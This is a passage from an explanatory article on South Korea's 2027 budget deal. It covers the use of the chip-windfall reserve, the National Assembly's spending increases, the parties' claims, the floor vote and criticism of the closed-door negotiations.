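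The law allows the government to repay debt but does not require it. Using the full reserve of 129.2 trillion won would reduce the debt to about 1,380 trillion won, below its 2026 level. The government could also repay nothing and save the money for a future downturn. The opposition had wanted the Assembly to decide this in the 2027 budget, but the law leaves the decision to the government.

The compromise also left the rules on investing the reserve largely unchanged. Hong Woo-hyung, the economist who objected to putting taxpayers' money into shares, told Park Kwang-on that this was still the basic problem. He asked whether 20% was really a small amount, and said the government should first use the chip windfall to reduce debt and prepare for future pension payments.

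### What the Assembly added

Most of the 10.3 trillion won in increases went to households and small businesses, according to Edaily's *내년 민생예산, 정부안比 10.3조 증액* (2026), because high prices and interest rates were hurting people who had gained little from the chip boom. According to Korea Pro, the wider support could soften the effect of higher rates.

The three largest areas were jobs, loans for people on low incomes, and housing. Together they received 2.9 trillion won, as Oh Jung Eun (2026) reports in *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*, on the government's official website. Ra Chang-hyun's *與野, 2년 연속 예산안 법정시한 내 '극적 합의'* (2026) lists the other increases in the parties' agreement:

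- **Children and education:** childcare fees for children under three, meals at daycare centres for those aged three to five, a time-limited programme of repairs to old school buildings, and scholarships at specialised private universities outside the capital
- **Small businesses:** help with restructuring debts
- **Farming and food:** discounts on farm and fishery products, and purchases of farmland for public leasing
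- **Veterans:** the largest rise ever in allowances such as the one for people who served in war

The Assembly also added 238.9 billion won so that children born between January and June 2027 would qualify for the government's new family benefits. These give parents 10 million won (over $7,000) for a first child, 12 million for a second and 15 million for each one after that. Families in favoured areas, such as those losing population, receive another 5 million. The child allowance is 200,000 won a month until the age of 13, or 300,000 in the favoured areas. Parents who look after a child under two at home receive another 300,000 a month.

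A smaller increase of 83.2 billion won will fund interest refunds for low-income borrowers who use a state-guaranteed loan scheme. Those who pay on time for a year get half of their interest back.

Some of the larger totals in reports of the final budget also include money the government had already proposed. Kim Deok-jun gives 2.56 trillion won for discounts on local shopping vouchers, up from 1.15 trillion in 2026, and 269.4 billion for young people's rent, up from 130 billion. Both comparisons are with the previous year, so they do not show how much the Assembly added. Edaily's *내년 보건복지 예산 290조 돌파* (2026) reports that health and welfare spending passed 290 trillion won, or 35.2% of the budget. The government had proposed 289 trillion for health, welfare and employment, so even the part of the budget that drew the most attention in the review changed very little relative to its size.

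AI and chips barely featured in the agreement, but the final budget includes 1 trillion won for the National Growth Fund, a separate fund that invests in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and other advanced industries. Do explains that public money will absorb losses first, to persuade private investors to invest.

### What the People Power Party won

After the vote, the People Power Party claimed credit for cutting borrowing by 5 trillion won, returning 10 trillion won to local governments, and lowering tuition costs at private universities. Cho Jung-hoon reports these claims alongside those of the other parties.

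The first is accurate, although Jeong himself played it down. *초과 세수 10.8조 '지방 재정' 지원* (Lee Woo-young, 2026) quotes him as saying that his party had wanted from the start to repay 50 trillion won, and that getting 5 trillion by holding out to the end was unsatisfying but a small reward.

The 10.8 trillion won that local governments will receive from the 2026 excess revenue is their usual 19.24% share of it. Jeong said that the government had tried to put this money into the fund too and that his party had protected it.

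That helps local governments, but it is separate from the 30.5 trillion won of 2027 revenue that his party had demanded for them. That revenue still goes into the fund. The agreement provides another 5 trillion won from other sources, bringing the total to 15.8 trillion won, about half of what local governments stand to lose. The agreement does not guarantee them the same help in 2028.

The claim about tuition is the weakest. The party had wanted 2.73 trillion won for tuition, but the agreement mentions only scholarships at specialised private universities, which would help far fewer people.

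### What the government and the economists said

The Democratic Party kept the fund and the government's main programmes but had to accept more spending, which it probably did not mind. Its leader, Kim Min-seok, wrote on social media that the budget showed that Lee's government and the party were determined to achieve growth, economic recovery and sound public finances together. Han promised to make sure that companies' success led to investment and jobs in the regions and that neighbourhood shops benefited from the recovery.

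In a statement reported in Moon Jang-won's *靑 "내년도 예산안 여야 합의 통과에 감사"* (2026), the presidential office thanked both parties and called the fund an important cornerstone for building an "irreplaceable Korea". It also said that cutting bond issues by a further 5 trillion won would make public finances sounder as the budget grew. That cut equals about 0.3% of the national debt.

Some of the economists Park Kwang-on consulted called the deal a reasonable compromise. They said it secured money to change the structure of the economy, gave the Assembly more control over the fund, and left the government free to decide how to use the savings as conditions changed. Others complained that the Assembly had chosen to increase spending when it could have used more of the money to reduce borrowing.

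Both descriptions are fair. The Assembly gained some control, but it was also the first to draw on the reserve, taking 4.1 trillion won for its own increases before the fund had opened. This was in a boom year, with no tax shortfall to cover. The amount is only about 3% of the final reserve, and the larger inflow from 2026 more than made up for it. But future negotiators may find the precedent convenient, because drawing on the reserve lets both parties avoid choosing between their programmes.

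### The vote

The plenary session was due to begin at 6 p.m., but the Assembly did not pass the budget until shortly before midnight. Of the 251 members present, 181 voted for it, 34 voted against and 36 abstained. It was the first time the parties had met the deadline by agreement two years in a row, according to Edaily's *'역대 최대' 825조 내년도 예산안 국회 본회의 통과* (2026).

The vote was more divided than the agreement suggests. The Rebuilding Korea Party criticised the budget, but it won only 12 seats at the last election, and other small parties and independents won about five. Even if all of their members had voted against or abstained, around 50 of the 70 members who withheld their support must have come from the two parties that made the deal.

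Most of them were probably in the People Power Party. The Democratic Party and its allies had won 175 seats, so their votes could account for nearly all of the 181 in favour. On 2 December, Jeong posed for photographs with Han and the written agreement, but many members of his party seem to have been unwilling to vote for it.

### The complaint about closed-door talks

Kim Joon-hyung, the Rebuilding Korea Party's floor leader, complained about the unrecorded talks and the closed-door meeting that produced the deal. He also said committee review of the fund bill had effectively stopped.

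The committee staff's doubts about the fund were public. Automatic referral let the negotiators decide which of those doubts to act on without leaving an official record of their reasons.

Kim's party took no part in the negotiations, so it had its own reasons to complain. His criticism is still justified, especially of the cuts. The opposition had promised to tackle 158 wasteful projects, but voters cannot tell from the agreement which of them the Assembly reduced, or what the opposition gave up in return for the other concessions.

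Members who had not taken part in the talks also had little time to study the agreement. News of it came out before ten in the morning, and officials then had to rewrite the budget and its related bills. About 14 hours after the news, the Assembly voted on 16.5 trillion won of cuts and increases and on a fund of more than 200 trillion won.
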